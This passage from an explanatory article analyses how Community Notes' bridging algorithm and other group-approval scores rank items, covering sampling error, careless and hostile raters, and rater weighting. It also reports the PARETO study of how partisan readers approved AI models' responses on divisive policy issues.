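With zero midway between the groups, the order is Q, P, R, as under the group-weighted mean. Changing the split from 50/50 to 70/30 barely alters the intercepts. In the third row, zero is at the average rater, because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and the order becomes P, Q, R, as under the person-weighted mean. In the last row, zero is closer to B, and the order happens to match the geometric mean's. No row gives the minimum's order, which has R first and P last.

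The intercept is a weighted sum of the two groups' approval rates, minus a constant. In the second row, the weights are 0.447 for A and 0.404 for B. A one-point rise in B's approval therefore always raises the intercept as much as a rise of about 0.9 points in A's, however far apart the groups are. The two arithmetic means also have a fixed ratio between the groups' weights. The core intercept is an average, shrunk by the penalties, with weights that depend largely on where zero falls.

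This is why P can pass, with an intercept above 0.40 in the first three rows, although 60% of B rejects it. When the two groups give equal numbers of ratings, a note needs an average approval of 63% across them to pass, even if their individual approval rates are very different.

These notes might not pass on X. If every rater has the mean intercept of 0.17 that Selvam and colleagues report, the scores in the first row fall to .296, .326 and .287. The order is unchanged, but none of the notes passes, because passing now requires an average approval of 80%. A note with 100% approval on one side and 60% on the other would still meet that requirement.

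A note's intercept also depends on how many ratings the note has. The loss above scales a note's penalty with its number of ratings, but Selvam and colleagues explain that X's live system gives every note the same penalty, based on the average number of ratings per note. The intercepts of notes with more ratings than average therefore shrink less. If the notes have half the average number of ratings and the rater intercepts are zero, the first row becomes .392, .419 and .385, and only Q passes.

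Suppose instead that only one side rates a note and everyone approves. With factors of 0.5 and rater intercepts of zero, the note's intercept is .346, compared with .722 if both sides are unanimous, because the viewpoint term accounts for much of the one-sided support. Among strong partisans, a high intercept does require "Helpful" ratings from raters with a diversity of factors, as Wojcik and colleagues conclude and Selvam and colleagues say in similar terms. Moderate raters can produce a high intercept without that diversity. Unanimous support from one side alone clears 0.40 if the raters' factors are all below about 0.43, and if the factors are all zero, the intercept is .722 again.

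### Does the size of the majority matter?

The programmer Jonathan Warden argues that the intercept hardly depends on how many users are on each side, in an essay reposted by Blinking Robots as *Understanding Bridge-Based mostly Rating* (2024). He imagines a post that all the right-wing users like and all the left-wing users dislike. The best line through their votes must run from one cluster to the other, so its slope is much the same with 100 right-wing users and two left-wing ones as with equal numbers. On his reading, the intercept shows how a post would do if the two sides were the same size.

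If there are no penalties and everyone in a group is at the same point, a least-squares line passes through both groups' average ratings, whatever the groups' sizes. The intercept, which is the line's height at zero, is then a weighted average of those two ratings. Each group's weight is the other group's distance from zero, divided by the distance between the groups. The groups count equally if zero lies midway between them. If group A is at +0.3 and group B is at −0.7, A's weight is 0.7 and B's is 0.3.

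The equal-balance reading therefore depends on where zero lies. In the third row of the table, the order is the same as under the person-weighted mean only because A's weight of 0.7 happens to equal its share of the ratings.

The penalties also weaken the argument when one side is tiny. If Warden's 100 users are at +0.5 and the other two at −0.5, and the penalties are those for a note with an average number of ratings, the larger side supplies 98% of the ratings and gets 79% of the total weight. A note that only the 100 like has an intercept of 0.336, while one that only the two like has an intercept of 0.020. With equal numbers on each side, both would have an intercept of 0.287. Warden is right that the slope of the first note barely changes (0.88 instead of 0.89), but the intercept still favours the majority.

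This effect is small when the minority is larger. With a 70/30 split and zero midway, A gets 52.5% of the weight. The effect also shrinks as ratings accumulate, because X's penalty stays the same while the evidence grows. At the same 50-to-1 ratio but with ten times as many ratings on average, the larger side's share of the weight falls from 79% to 56%.

Warden also disputes the usual description of the algorithm as requiring support from diverse perspectives. He thinks it is more accurate to say that a note must be rated highly regardless of diversity. The case of the unanimous raters at zero supports his view, at least for the core model.

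### Where zero falls

Zero on the factor scale has no fixed political meaning. If every rater's factor rises by a constant $c$ and every note's intercept falls by $c f_n$, all the predictions stay the same:

$$(f_u + c)\,f_n + (i_n - c f_n) = f_u f_n + i_n$$

The ratings alone therefore can't determine where zero is, and the penalties have to settle it. The penalty on rater factors pulls zero towards the average rater. The penalty on note intercepts pulls it towards wherever the intercepts are smallest overall. At the best fit the two balance, which for the loss given above means that, averaging over all ratings,

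$$\text{average } f_u = \frac{0.15}{0.03} \times \text{average } (i_n f_n) = 5 \times \text{average } (i_n f_n)$$

If a note's intercept has no relation to its factor and their products average zero, the average rater is at zero, as in the third row of the table, where the majority's favourite wins. If notes that lean towards the majority also tend to have higher intercepts, zero moves away from the majority and the minority's weight rises. An average product of only 0.04 would put the average rater at +0.2, as in the second row.

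When Warden ran his own implementation on a sample of X's data, he found a clump of raters on the right-leaning side of zero, so zero was not in the middle of the raters. This suggests the second row, where the minority gets more weight than its share of the raters would give it. But Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero, which keeps the products small and zero fairly close to the average rater. Neither observation is precise enough to establish whether P or Q would come first on X.

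Real raters are also spread along the scale rather than grouped at two points. Selvam and colleagues treat the range from −0.5 to 0.5 as covering most of them. A penalty that doesn't grow with the number of ratings has the most effect on raters who have given only a few. If X applies such a penalty to raters as it does to notes, newcomers' factors will be closer to zero than their politics warrant, and a group of new partisans can look like a group of centrists. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that after accounting for viewpoint, the model gives every rater equal influence, so careful raters count no more than careless ones.

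There is no settled definition of a centrist rater. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* counts raters between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral. X's Community Notes documentation describes a supporting model that uses a range of −0.3 to 0.3. That model can delay a note's publication by up to three hours but doesn't decide its final status.

The scale can also differ between parts of the system. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), X runs the same kind of model on several slices of the data, including separate models for particular topics. The same rater can be on opposite sides of zero in a topic model and the main model. This partly answers the worry that the groups that matter in one argument may be irrelevant in the next.

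### Rules that act more like a veto

X has added requirements beyond the 0.40 threshold, and some of them let a dissatisfied side block a note. For example, X's published scoring code withholds "Helpful" status from a note whose factor is above 0.50 or below −0.50.

With equal numbers of ratings and rater factors of ±0.5, a note's factor is 0.893 times the gap between the two groups' approval rates. P's gap is 56 points, so its factor is 0.50, the most the rule allows. Q's factor is 0.24 and R's is 0.02. With the 70/30 split, P's factor rises to 0.55, which is over the cap, so P is blocked. If the scale is shifted to put the average rater at zero, P's factor with the same split is 0.49 and it passes.

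The cap limits the gap between the groups' approval rates, so when A is unanimous it also sets a lower limit on B's approval. That limit is 44% if the groups supply equal numbers of ratings, 50% if B supplies 30% of them, and 93% if B supplies only 5%. At 5%, with 50 people in B, four objections would be enough to block the note. If the note were instead scored by the minimum, it would take 26 objections to keep it below 50%.

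The requirement is so high because the penalties make the model attribute some of A's support to viewpoint even when B agrees. Even when both groups approve unanimously, the note's factor is 0.47 if B supplies 5% of the ratings. B's approval would need to be 70% instead of 93% with raters of average leniency, and 55% with rater intercepts of zero but ten times the average number of ratings. A small minority's veto under the cap is therefore strongest on notes with few ratings.

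Selvam and colleagues report that a note also needs at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters with positive factors and at least four from raters with negative factors, and sometimes more. Without this rule, a note could meet the intercept threshold and stay under the cap with ratings from only one side. For example, if every rater has a factor of +0.2 and average leniency, and all of them approve, the note's intercept and factor are both 0.489, which is above the threshold and below the cap.

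This rule requires a minimum number of supporters rather than a share, so its strength depends on how many people have rated the note. If five people from one side have rated it and two of them object, the note is one supporter short. If 300 have rated it, P's 40% approval gives it 120 supporters, and the rule would hold the note back only if at least 297 of the 300 refused their support. In the five-rater case, the two objectors can only delay the note, because it meets the requirement once one more person on their side rates it "Helpful".

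The rule also depends on the sign of a rater's factor, not its size. Four raters at +0.01 and four at −0.01 satisfy it, although they hardly differ in viewpoint. A partisan whose estimated factor is close to zero and has the wrong sign can count as a supporter from the side they oppose.

X also takes into account why raters object to a note. Raters can attach tags to a "Not helpful" rating, for instance to report that a note's sources are missing or unreliable. According to Selvam and colleagues, many such tags can raise the required intercept from 0.40 to 0.50. With rater intercepts of zero and equal numbers of ratings, P, Q and R would all fail at 0.50. The Community Notes documentation describes a stricter rule for the tag "Incorrect". If the tag is surprisingly common among raters whom the model would not expect to use it, the note faces a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal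 blocks it entirely. A few of these tags from raters likely to favour the note can therefore count for more than many from raters likely to oppose it.

X uses the two sides' approval rates directly when rejecting notes. Under a rule added in February 2025, a note becomes "Not Helpful" if at least three people on each side have rated it, its average rating is at most 0.4 on each side, and the mean of those two averages is at most 0.3. With enough raters, a note with averages of 0.40 and 0.20 is rejected. The rule doesn't apply to a note with averages of 0.45 and 0.05, even though their mean is lower, because an average above 0.4 on either side is enough to prevent rejection under this rule. Such a note may still fail on its intercept.

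All the rules that depend on sides use the model's single axis, so they do little to protect a minority that differs in some other way. Suppose 15% of the raters on each side belong to a religious group that finds a note offensive. They all reject it and everyone else approves, so the note has 85% approval on both sides. If the two sides give equal numbers of ratings and have average leniency, the note's intercept is .443 and its factor is zero. It passes the threshold, the cap and the count of supporters. Only the objectors' tags might stop it.

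A second factor could pick up such a division if it were common enough across notes. In the pilot data, however, adding one reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra factors may capture differences in writing style, tone or humour. The algorithm would then require agreement between raters with different tastes in humour, for example.

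## Small samples, careless raters and hostile raters

The calculations so far have treated each group's approval rate as known. In practice it is an estimate from a limited number of people, some of whom answer carelessly, are assigned to the wrong group or want the item to fail. These problems distort some of the four scores much more than others.

### How sampling error affects each score

Suppose that 70% of every group would approve of an item if everyone voted, and that 30 people from each group rate it. Each observed rate then has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, which is roughly how far it typically lands from the truth. Some groups come out above 70% and others below, and the minimum always takes the lowest. Its expected value is approximately

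$$E[\min] \approx p - c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true approval rate, $n$ is the number of raters per group, and $c_k$ is how far the lowest of $k$ random draws from a normal distribution falls below the average, in standard deviations. The value of $c_k$ is 0.56 for two groups, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The expected minimum is therefore about 65% with two groups, 60% with five and 57% with ten. Raising the number of raters to 300 per group brings the five-group figure up to 67%.

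The bias is largest when all the groups approve of an item equally, because any of them might happen to come out lowest. If 62% of one group and 90% of the other four approve of a second item, the same group nearly always comes last, so the expected minimum is very close to the true 62%. With five groups of 30, this divisive item has a higher minimum on average than the 70% item, although its true minimum is eight points lower. Sampling error therefore lowers the scores of evenly liked items the most, and these are the items the minimum is supposed to find.

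The averages do much better than the minimum. With five groups of 30 raters and 70% approval in every group, the person-weighted mean, the group-weighted mean and the geometric mean all have a standard error of 3.7 points and almost no bias. The minimum has a standard error of 5.6 points and is, on average, almost 10 points too low. Adding five more groups of 30 reduces the averages' standard error to 2.6 points but increases the minimum's bias.

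The averages differ from one another when the groups do. This table gives the standard errors for the three AI responses from the earlier example, with 70 raters from group A and 30 from group B.

| Response | Person-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (96%, 40%) | .031 | .046 | .070 | .089 |
| Q (85%, 58%) | .040 | .050 | .057 | .090 |
| R (68%, 66%) | .047 | .051 | .052 | .063 |

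The person-weighted mean is the most precise because it gives less weight to groups with fewer raters. The geometric mean magnifies B's sampling error just as it magnifies B's approval, so P, where B is far behind, has the largest error in that column. R's minimum looks comparatively precise, but its expected value is .628 instead of .66.

With 100 raters, none of the four winners is secure. If different people rate each response, the winner's expected lead over the runner-up is about half the standard error of the difference, whichever score the organisers choose. With 1,000 raters, the leads are between 1.3 and 2.1 standard errors. The largest is R's lead over Q under the minimum, so a noisy score can still give the clearest ranking if it separates the responses widely enough.

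The geometric mean is also unreliable when a group has very few raters. If only five people from B rate P, there is an 8% chance that none of them approves, even though 40% of B would. P's score is then zero, however many people in A approve.

### Careless answers and wrong labels

People who click at random approve about half the time, so they pull their group's rate towards 50%. Suppose that 80% of each of five equal groups approve of an item, but a third of the raters in one group answer at random. That group's rate falls to 70%, and so does the minimum. The other three scores drop by only about two points, because the careless raters make up less than 7% of the total.

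Random answers have the opposite effect in a group that mostly dislikes the item. If 20% of B answer at random, P's minimum rises from .40 to .42. Raters who approve of everything distort the score more. If they make up a third of B, P's minimum rises to .60, and the score no longer shows the majority's objection.

Wrong group labels also hide disagreement. A participant may misread the survey question, or a clustering algorithm may assign someone to a group based on a few votes. Suppose group A has 700 raters and group B has 300, and 20% of each group have the other group's label. The raters labelled B then include 240 members of B and 140 members of A.

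| Response | Approval among raters labelled A | Approval among raters labelled B | Group-weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90.6% | 60.6% | **.756** | .741 | .606 |
| Q | 82.4% | 67.9% | .752 | **.748** | **.679** |
| R | 67.8% | 66.7% | .673 | .673 | .667 |

The minimum now puts Q first instead of R, and the group-weighted mean puts P first instead of Q. The person-weighted mean doesn't use the group labels, so it stays the same. The gap between the groups on P has shrunk from 56 points to 30, although nobody has changed their mind.

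These mistakes affect the smaller group more. The 140 A raters mislabelled as B make up 37% of the raters labelled B, while the 60 B raters mislabelled as A make up less than 10% of those labelled A. If labels were assigned at random, each group would be a random sample of all the raters, and every score would approach the person-weighted mean, apart from the minimum's downward bias. Recruiting more raters removes that bias but does not correct wrong labels.

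### Three remedies and what they cost a small group

The simplest remedy is to add pseudo-votes, a few imaginary votes for and against, to each group's count. With one of each, the estimate is the number of approvals plus one, divided by the number of raters plus two. If all five members of a group disapprove, their rate becomes 14% instead of zero. Polis smooths its approval rates this way before multiplying them. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, add half a vote for and half a vote against when they estimate the weekly share of posts that received a helpful note.

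Pseudo-votes weaken a small group's veto. If 950 people in one group all approve and 50 in another all object, adding one approval and one objection to each group gives a geometric mean of .14. With groups of 95 and five, the geometric mean is .38, although the opinions and proportions are the same.

Partial pooling is more ambitious. It pulls each group's rate towards the item's overall rate $\bar a$, and pulls harder when the group is small:

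$$\tilde a_g = \frac{n_g\, a_g + m\,\bar a}{n_g + m}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the pull, counted in votes. It should be smaller when groups really differ more. For an item with 79% overall approval, $m$ is about 20 if groups typically lie nine points from the overall rate, but about 3 if they lie 20 points away. An analyst who estimates $m$ from mostly uncontroversial items will therefore pool too strongly on the few that split the groups, which are the ones where the choice of score matters.

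Pooling reduces the minimum's bias. In the example with five groups of 30 raters and 70% approval in each, setting $m$ to 20 raises the expected minimum from 60% to 64%. But it does so by partly replacing a small group's opinion with everyone else's. An analyst who wants to avoid this can pool towards the average of the groups, or towards predictions from the group's own votes on similar items.

The third remedy is to replace the estimate with a confidence bound, the lowest or highest value that is reasonably compatible with the data. Alimohammadi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works tolerably in small samples, to report uncertainty about shares of notes. The next table applies all three remedies to B's 40% approval of P, holding the overall rate at 79.2%.

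| Raters in B | One pseudo-vote each way | Pooled, $m$ = 20 | Lower 95% bound | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .43 | .71 | .12 | .77 |
| 30 | .41 | .56 | .25 | .58 |
| 300 | .40 | .42 | .35 | .46 |

A lower bound protects a small group from items it might dislike, but it also blocks items the group likes. If seven of ten members approve, the lower bound is 40%. Three members can't get an item over a 50% threshold even if they all approve. An upper bound has the reverse problem, since three members who all object can't bring it below 50%. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer may differ between publishing a fact-check and choosing a statement for discussion.

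Community Notes is cautious about rating a note as helpful. According to *Community Notes by X*, an essay on the algorithm, it refits the model several times with extra extreme ratings from imaginary raters, and uses the lower end of the resulting scores to decide.

The penalties in the matrix-factorization model are also a kind of pooling. Goyal and colleagues explain that each penalty is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For a note's intercept, the penalty has the same effect as adding pseudo-ratings that match what the raters' leniency alone would predict. If notes average 92 ratings, X's penalty is equivalent to about 14 pseudo-ratings. If the global mean and the raters' average leniency are also both 0.17, and the raters' factors average zero, a note that every rater finds helpful needs 22 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold.

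### Simulating the intercept

It is hard to count the algorithm's mistakes on real notes because nobody knows how helpful those notes truly are. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated notes and raters instead. They gave each note a true helpfulness (its intercept) and viewpoint (its factor), gave each rater a leniency and a viewpoint, generated ratings from these numbers and ran X's published code on them. They counted a note as truly helpful if its true intercept was above 0.40 and its true factor was between −0.50 and 0.50, the same limits the algorithm applies to its estimates.

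Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, so fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of rater and note had a rating. As in X's data, some notes attracted far more ratings than others. They also tuned the simulation to reproduce X's mix of "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" ratings.

Truong and colleagues use four error rates:

- The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm leaves unpublished.
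- The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are truly unhelpful.
- The infiltration rate is the share of truly unhelpful notes that the algorithm publishes.
- The waste rate is the share of unpublished notes that are truly helpful.

The first and last measures both count good notes that readers never see, but their values can be very different. If most notes are poor, an algorithm can suppress half of the good ones and still have a low waste rate.

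In a preliminary test, all of 2,000 raters rated all of 2,000 notes. The algorithm did well, with a suppression rate of 1.3%, a pollution rate of 7.0%, an infiltration rate of 2.7% and a waste rate of 0.5%. With realistically sparse ratings, infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%, but Truong and colleagues report suppression above 40% across the conditions they tried, even though every rater was honest. (Elsewhere they put it at 30% to 40% in the most favourable condition.)

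The two tests differed in sparsity, but true helpfulness also varied twice as much from note to note in the larger datasets. Still, the penalty on intercepts is a good reason to expect suppression when ratings are scarce. The larger datasets averaged 92 ratings per note but included notes with as few as five, and by the calculation above, a note with fewer than 22 would usually fail however much its raters liked it. X would label such a note as needing more ratings. Truong and colleagues count it as suppressed, which is fair from the point of view of a reader who sees the post without the note, but failing to show a note because it has too few ratings is different from misjudging it.

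Differences in leniency among raters increased suppression, to above 80% when the differences were large. A simulated rater nearly always answers "Helpful" if the model's four terms add up to well over one half. When leniency has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 93% of raters answer "Helpful" to a politically neutral note at the 0.40 cutoff. At a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 73% do, because many more raters are too harsh to approve it. This helps to explain the extra suppression, since the model can correct for harshness only as far as it can estimate each rater's harshness, and the penalties shrink those estimates.

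Pollution was most sensitive to polarized notes, reaching almost 80%. This is partly because few notes count as truly helpful when most have extreme viewpoints, so a modest number of mistakes makes up a large share of what the algorithm publishes. Suppression and pollution both rose when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

### Hostile raters

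Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated honestly except on truly helpful notes, where they reversed their rating. When these raters attacked helpful notes of every viewpoint, the algorithm broke down once they made up about 12% of raters. Suppression reached 100%, meaning that no truly helpful notes were published, and so did pollution, the share of published notes that were not truly helpful. When the bad raters reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, the breakdown took more than 20% bad raters.

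Other bad raters attacked only helpful notes with one viewpoint. The suppression rate for those notes began to climb at about 5% bad raters and reached 100% at about 20%, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were hardly affected. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. Suppressing 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on the honest raters. It took the fewest attackers when the honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to viewpoint.

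X's filter for unreliable raters, which removes people whose ratings too often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts, did not prevent this. It caught most of the indiscriminate attackers while they were rare, but once their share passed about 12%, they had shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable. When attackers targeted one viewpoint, most of the raters it removed were honest. Switching the filter off made little difference to the results.

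These breakdown figures depend on the strong assumptions that attackers know each note's true helpfulness exactly and leave alone any note below 0.40. With 12% bad raters, a neutral note just above 0.40 drops from about 93% "Helpful" ratings to 83%, while a note just below keeps its 93%, so the slightly worse note ranks ahead. Real attackers would misjudge many notes near 0.40, which should make the breakdown less abrupt.

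The "unhelpful" notes that get through are also better than that label suggests. When 25% of raters attacked one viewpoint, the notes published from that side had 55% less true helpfulness than those that deserved publication. Given how the simulation draws its notes, this implies that their average was about 0.34, not far below the cutoff, and that nearly nine in ten honest raters would call such a note helpful. So a pollution rate of 100% doesn't mean that the algorithm is publishing nonsense. Suppression is more serious because it removes the best notes.

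Two other assumptions have opposite effects on how vulnerable the system appears. Truong and colleagues applied only the intercept threshold and the cap on the factor, which makes the system look more vulnerable because it leaves out X's other safeguards, such as the minimum number of supporters from each side. They also scattered the bad raters at random over the notes, which makes it look less vulnerable. With more than a million raters in X's data, 12% would be more than 120,000 raters, but a much smaller group could supply 12% of the ratings on a single note if all its members rated that note.

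Truong and colleagues see their high suppression rates as consistent with X's record of leaving most notes unpublished. But many of those notes may have gone unpublished because they were poor or divisive. A 2025 Columbia Journalism Review article attributes the backlog to raters who never reach a consensus on an issue.

Careless raters do much less damage than hostile ones. Goyal and colleagues simulated ratings modelled on X's data from May to October 2024, with some raters answering at random, some always giving the same answer and some rating purely by viewpoint. As the share of such raters rose from zero to 50%, the standard model's error increased steadily. When their figures are converted into correlations, the agreement between true and estimated note quality falls from about .95 to .84. An average like this can hide mistakes around a threshold, but the main difference from hostile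 raters is that these raters weren't targeting the best notes.

Hostile raters can also manipulate the scores based on group approval, especially if people declare their own groups. Suppose 48 of A's 70 raters and 20 of B's 30 approve of an item. If newcomers claim to belong to B and all disapprove, 11 of them can bring the minimum below 50%, compared with 25 for the geometric mean, 34 for the group-weighted mean and 37 for the person-weighted mean. False members can also hide a group's objection. If 12 of B's 30 raters approve of P, six newcomers who claim to belong to B and approve would raise P's minimum from 40% to 50%.

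### When an objection raises the score

One more disapproval can never raise any of the scores based on group approval as long as the groups stay fixed, but it can raise the intercept. Selvam and colleagues derive the conditions under which the intercept rises by treating it as the result of fitting a line.

In their example, the existing raters cluster around a factor of −0.5 and all find the note helpful. Another rater, at −1, then rates it "Not Helpful". This pulls the left end of the line down while the cluster holds the line up at −0.5, so the line pivots and its height at zero, which is the intercept, goes up. Because of the objection, the model predicts that raters further to the right would like the note even more, although none of them has rated it.

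This happens only if the existing raters' factors are close together. In the example, their variance must be less than about 0.25, or about 0.22 after subtracting the penalty on the slope. A "Not Helpful" rating from the new rater then produces a higher intercept than a "Helpful" rating would.

The effect can be large. Suppose ten existing raters are all at −0.5 and of average leniency, with the penalties from the loss function given earlier. The new rater's objection raises the note's intercept from .275 to .499, whereas approval would have raised it only to .325. X would still not publish this note, because it has no supporters with positive factors. Selvam and colleagues call such cases unusual but consider the property undesirable. It is also hard to defend to a contributor who has just tried to vote a note down.

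Selvam and colleagues also found that a few coordinated ratings can push some notes over the threshold in the core model. X has since added a check that recomputes a note's score using only the ratings X solicited from sampled contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. A score based on a quarter of the ratings has twice the standard error, so X has to tolerate some difference between the scores or it will hold back sound notes by chance.

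### Giving reliable raters more weight

Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that judging raters by their agreement with the algorithm's verdicts encourages people to guess the verdict instead of giving their own view. In a proposal first posted in March 2026, they judge raters by consistency instead. Their method fits the usual model and takes each rating's residual, the difference between the actual and the predicted rating. It then refits the model, weighting each rater by

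$$w_u = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_u^2}$$

where $\hat\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of that rater's residuals. Someone whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 gets four times the weight of someone at 0.4. A person who often disagrees with the majority keeps their influence if the model can account for the disagreement by their viewpoint and leniency.

The researchers tested the method on X's data by predicting each week's ratings from the weeks before, over about a year ending in June 2024. On average, the mean absolute residual was 5.73% lower than with the standard model, and the median was 27.99% lower. The much larger fall in the median suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already fairly good and did little for the worst ones. The test measures how well the model predicts ratings, not how well it finds the most helpful notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove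 that their weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness in large samples if people report their honest opinions and the model describes those opinions correctly.

Goyal and colleagues object to this kind of weighting because the easiest raters to predict are often strict partisans, whose viewpoint explains nearly all their ratings. Raters who always give the same answer are predictable too. People whose politics don't fit on a single axis have larger residuals, although they may be the most thoughtful. When Goyal and colleagues calculated a similar weight for raters on X, it was much higher for raters with more extreme factors.

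Their alternative gives each rater a quality sensitivity, $\rho_u$, and replaces the note's intercept, $i_n$, with $\rho_u i_n$. A rater has high sensitivity if they tend to rate notes with high intercepts above notes with low ones, after the model has accounted for viewpoint and leniency. A pure partisan has low sensitivity, however predictable their ratings are. Sensitivity seems to be a real trait, at least among raters with many ratings. Estimates from two random halves of a person's ratings had a correlation of .89 among raters with at least 500 ratings, but only .33 among those with 20 to 50.

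On 45 million ratings, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings per note to match the standard model's accuracy. This test compared each model with its own later estimates, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would have done well. The simulation with known answers is better evidence. When half of the raters were bad, the correlation between true and estimated quality was about .90, compared with .84 for the standard model. In simulated coordinated attacks, the squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller with the new model.

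The measure $\rho_u$ still judges quality by the raters' collective judgement, so a careful rater who sees a flaw that everyone else has missed loses influence for pointing it out. This is close to the problem that Alimohammadi and colleagues set out to solve. The loss is usually modest, since 98% of raters have between 0.48 and 1.45 times their normal weight.

Either kind of weight would need care in a small group. Suppose nine of a group's ten raters have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the tenth rater's have a standard deviation of 0.1. The consistency rule would give the tenth rater 64% of the group's total weight, and the group's average would be about as precise as an equally weighted average of 2.4 people. If that group is also the least approving, the minimum across groups depends largely on one person's ratings.

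## Studies in which people rated AI-written text

Responses P, Q and R are an invented example in which the scores disagree. Stray and colleagues collected enough ratings to check whether the scores also disagree about real AI responses, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

### How the PARETO study worked

The study covers 20 policy questions that divide Americans, with ten prompts for each. Nearly all the prompts are lightly edited Reddit posts, and they range from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They include a neutral question about whether abortion should be legal and a more charged one about why affirmative action isn't racist.

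Each of the 200 prompts has eight responses of up to about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five are the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote a response arguing for the policy, another arguing against it, and a balanced one. For the balanced response, it condensed the two one-sided responses into paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Each side's paragraph came first for half of the prompts.

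The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four randomly chosen issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". A majority took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others, so a single party label would have misclassified them on at least one issue.

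Each response had only about 19 readers, too few to compare individual responses. Stray and colleagues therefore combined the ratings from the ten prompts on each issue, which gives about 186 approval ratings per issue for each type of response. If the two sides are equally large and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average has a standard error of about three points, and the gap between the sides has a standard error of more than four points. The winner on a single issue is therefore often uncertain, but averages over all 20 issues are much more precise.

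### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral response as the one with maximum equal approval, meaning the response on the Pareto frontier with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides. They also consider choosing the response on the frontier with the ratio of the two sides' approval closest to 1, or the one with the highest minimum, which is the approval of the less approving side.

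In theory, choosing by the difference, the ratio or the minimum gives the same response. Along the frontier, raising one side's approval lowers the other's. If the frontier is unbroken and runs from responses that one side prefers to responses that the other prefers, it must cross the line of equal approval exactly once. At that point the difference is zero and the ratio is 1. The minimum is also at its highest, because moving along the frontier in either direction lowers one side's approval.

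Stray and colleagues expect the true frontier to be nearly continuous, since small edits to a text can shift approval slightly. But a study can test only a few responses, and possibly none has exactly equal approval from both sides. Suppose one response has 85% approval on one side and 60% on the other, while a second has 45% and 69%. The difference rule picks the second because its gap is 24 points instead of 25. The ratio and the minimum both pick the first, which seems the better choice because its lower approval is 60% instead of 45%. But for the earlier pair, where one response has 70% and 62% and the other has 60% and 66%, the ratio and the difference both pick the second, while the minimum picks the first.

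The three rules gave nearly the same results on the PARETO data. The balanced response won on 12 of the 20 issues under every rule, and GPT's default won on three. Claude's default won on two issues and Gemini's on three under the difference and the ratio, and these two counts were reversed under the minimum. Stray and colleagues attribute this agreement largely to the balanced response, which was on the frontier for 17 issues and usually had nearly equal approval from both sides.

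### How the scores rank the responses

The next table applies three scores to each side's average approval over the 20 issues.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Group-weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | .68 | .69 | **.685** | **.685** | **.68** |
| Claude, default | .64 | .70 | .670 | .669 | .64 |
| GPT, default | .60 | .72 | .660 | .657 | .60 |
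| Gemini, default | .62 | .69 | .655 | .654 | .62 |
| Llama, default | .59 | .70 | .645 | .643 | .59 |
| GPT, conservative | .74 | .48 | .610 | .596 | .48 |
| GPT, liberal | .47 | .75 | .610 | .594 | .47 |
| Grok, default | .60 | .61 | .605 | .605 | .60 |

The balanced response ranks first and Claude's default second on all three scores. It would also rank first on the person-weighted mean unless the conservative side made up more than 78% of raters or less than about 27%.

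The scores' rankings differ more for the lower-rated responses. Grok's default has the lowest group-weighted mean, but its minimum equals that of GPT's default. Its minimum is also higher than that of Llama's default, even though Llama's gets nine more points from liberals and only one fewer from conservatives. Grok's average gap is one point, the same as the balanced response's, although the balanced response scores eight points higher with both groups. Without the restriction to the frontier, the smallest-gap rule would rank the two equally.

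Averaging over issues before taking the minimum raises the score of a model whose lean changes from issue to issue, because opposite leans cancel out. Grok's default response, for instance, leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. When Stray and colleagues took the minimum for each issue first and then averaged, Grok's score fell to .56, below Llama's .58, while the balanced response scored .67. With two groups, the minimum is the group-weighted mean minus half the gap, so these figures imply that the typical gap on a single issue was about nine points for Grok and three for the balanced response.

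The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones, so the ranking of the defaults may no longer hold. The balanced response had an advantage because only GPT was told to present both sides. The results show that a short prompt can produce a more widely acceptable answer than the defaults, but not which model would write the best balanced answer.

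### When balance is expensive

Compared with a response written from one side's perspective, the balanced response received, on average, about six points less approval from that side and 21 points more from the other. The balanced response therefore does better on all three scores.

Balanced responses did worse on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced response was 26% lower than their approval of the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval of the balanced response was 14% lower than their approval of the liberal one. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to readers who object to any mention of the other side's case. One participant complained about a balanced response on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides.

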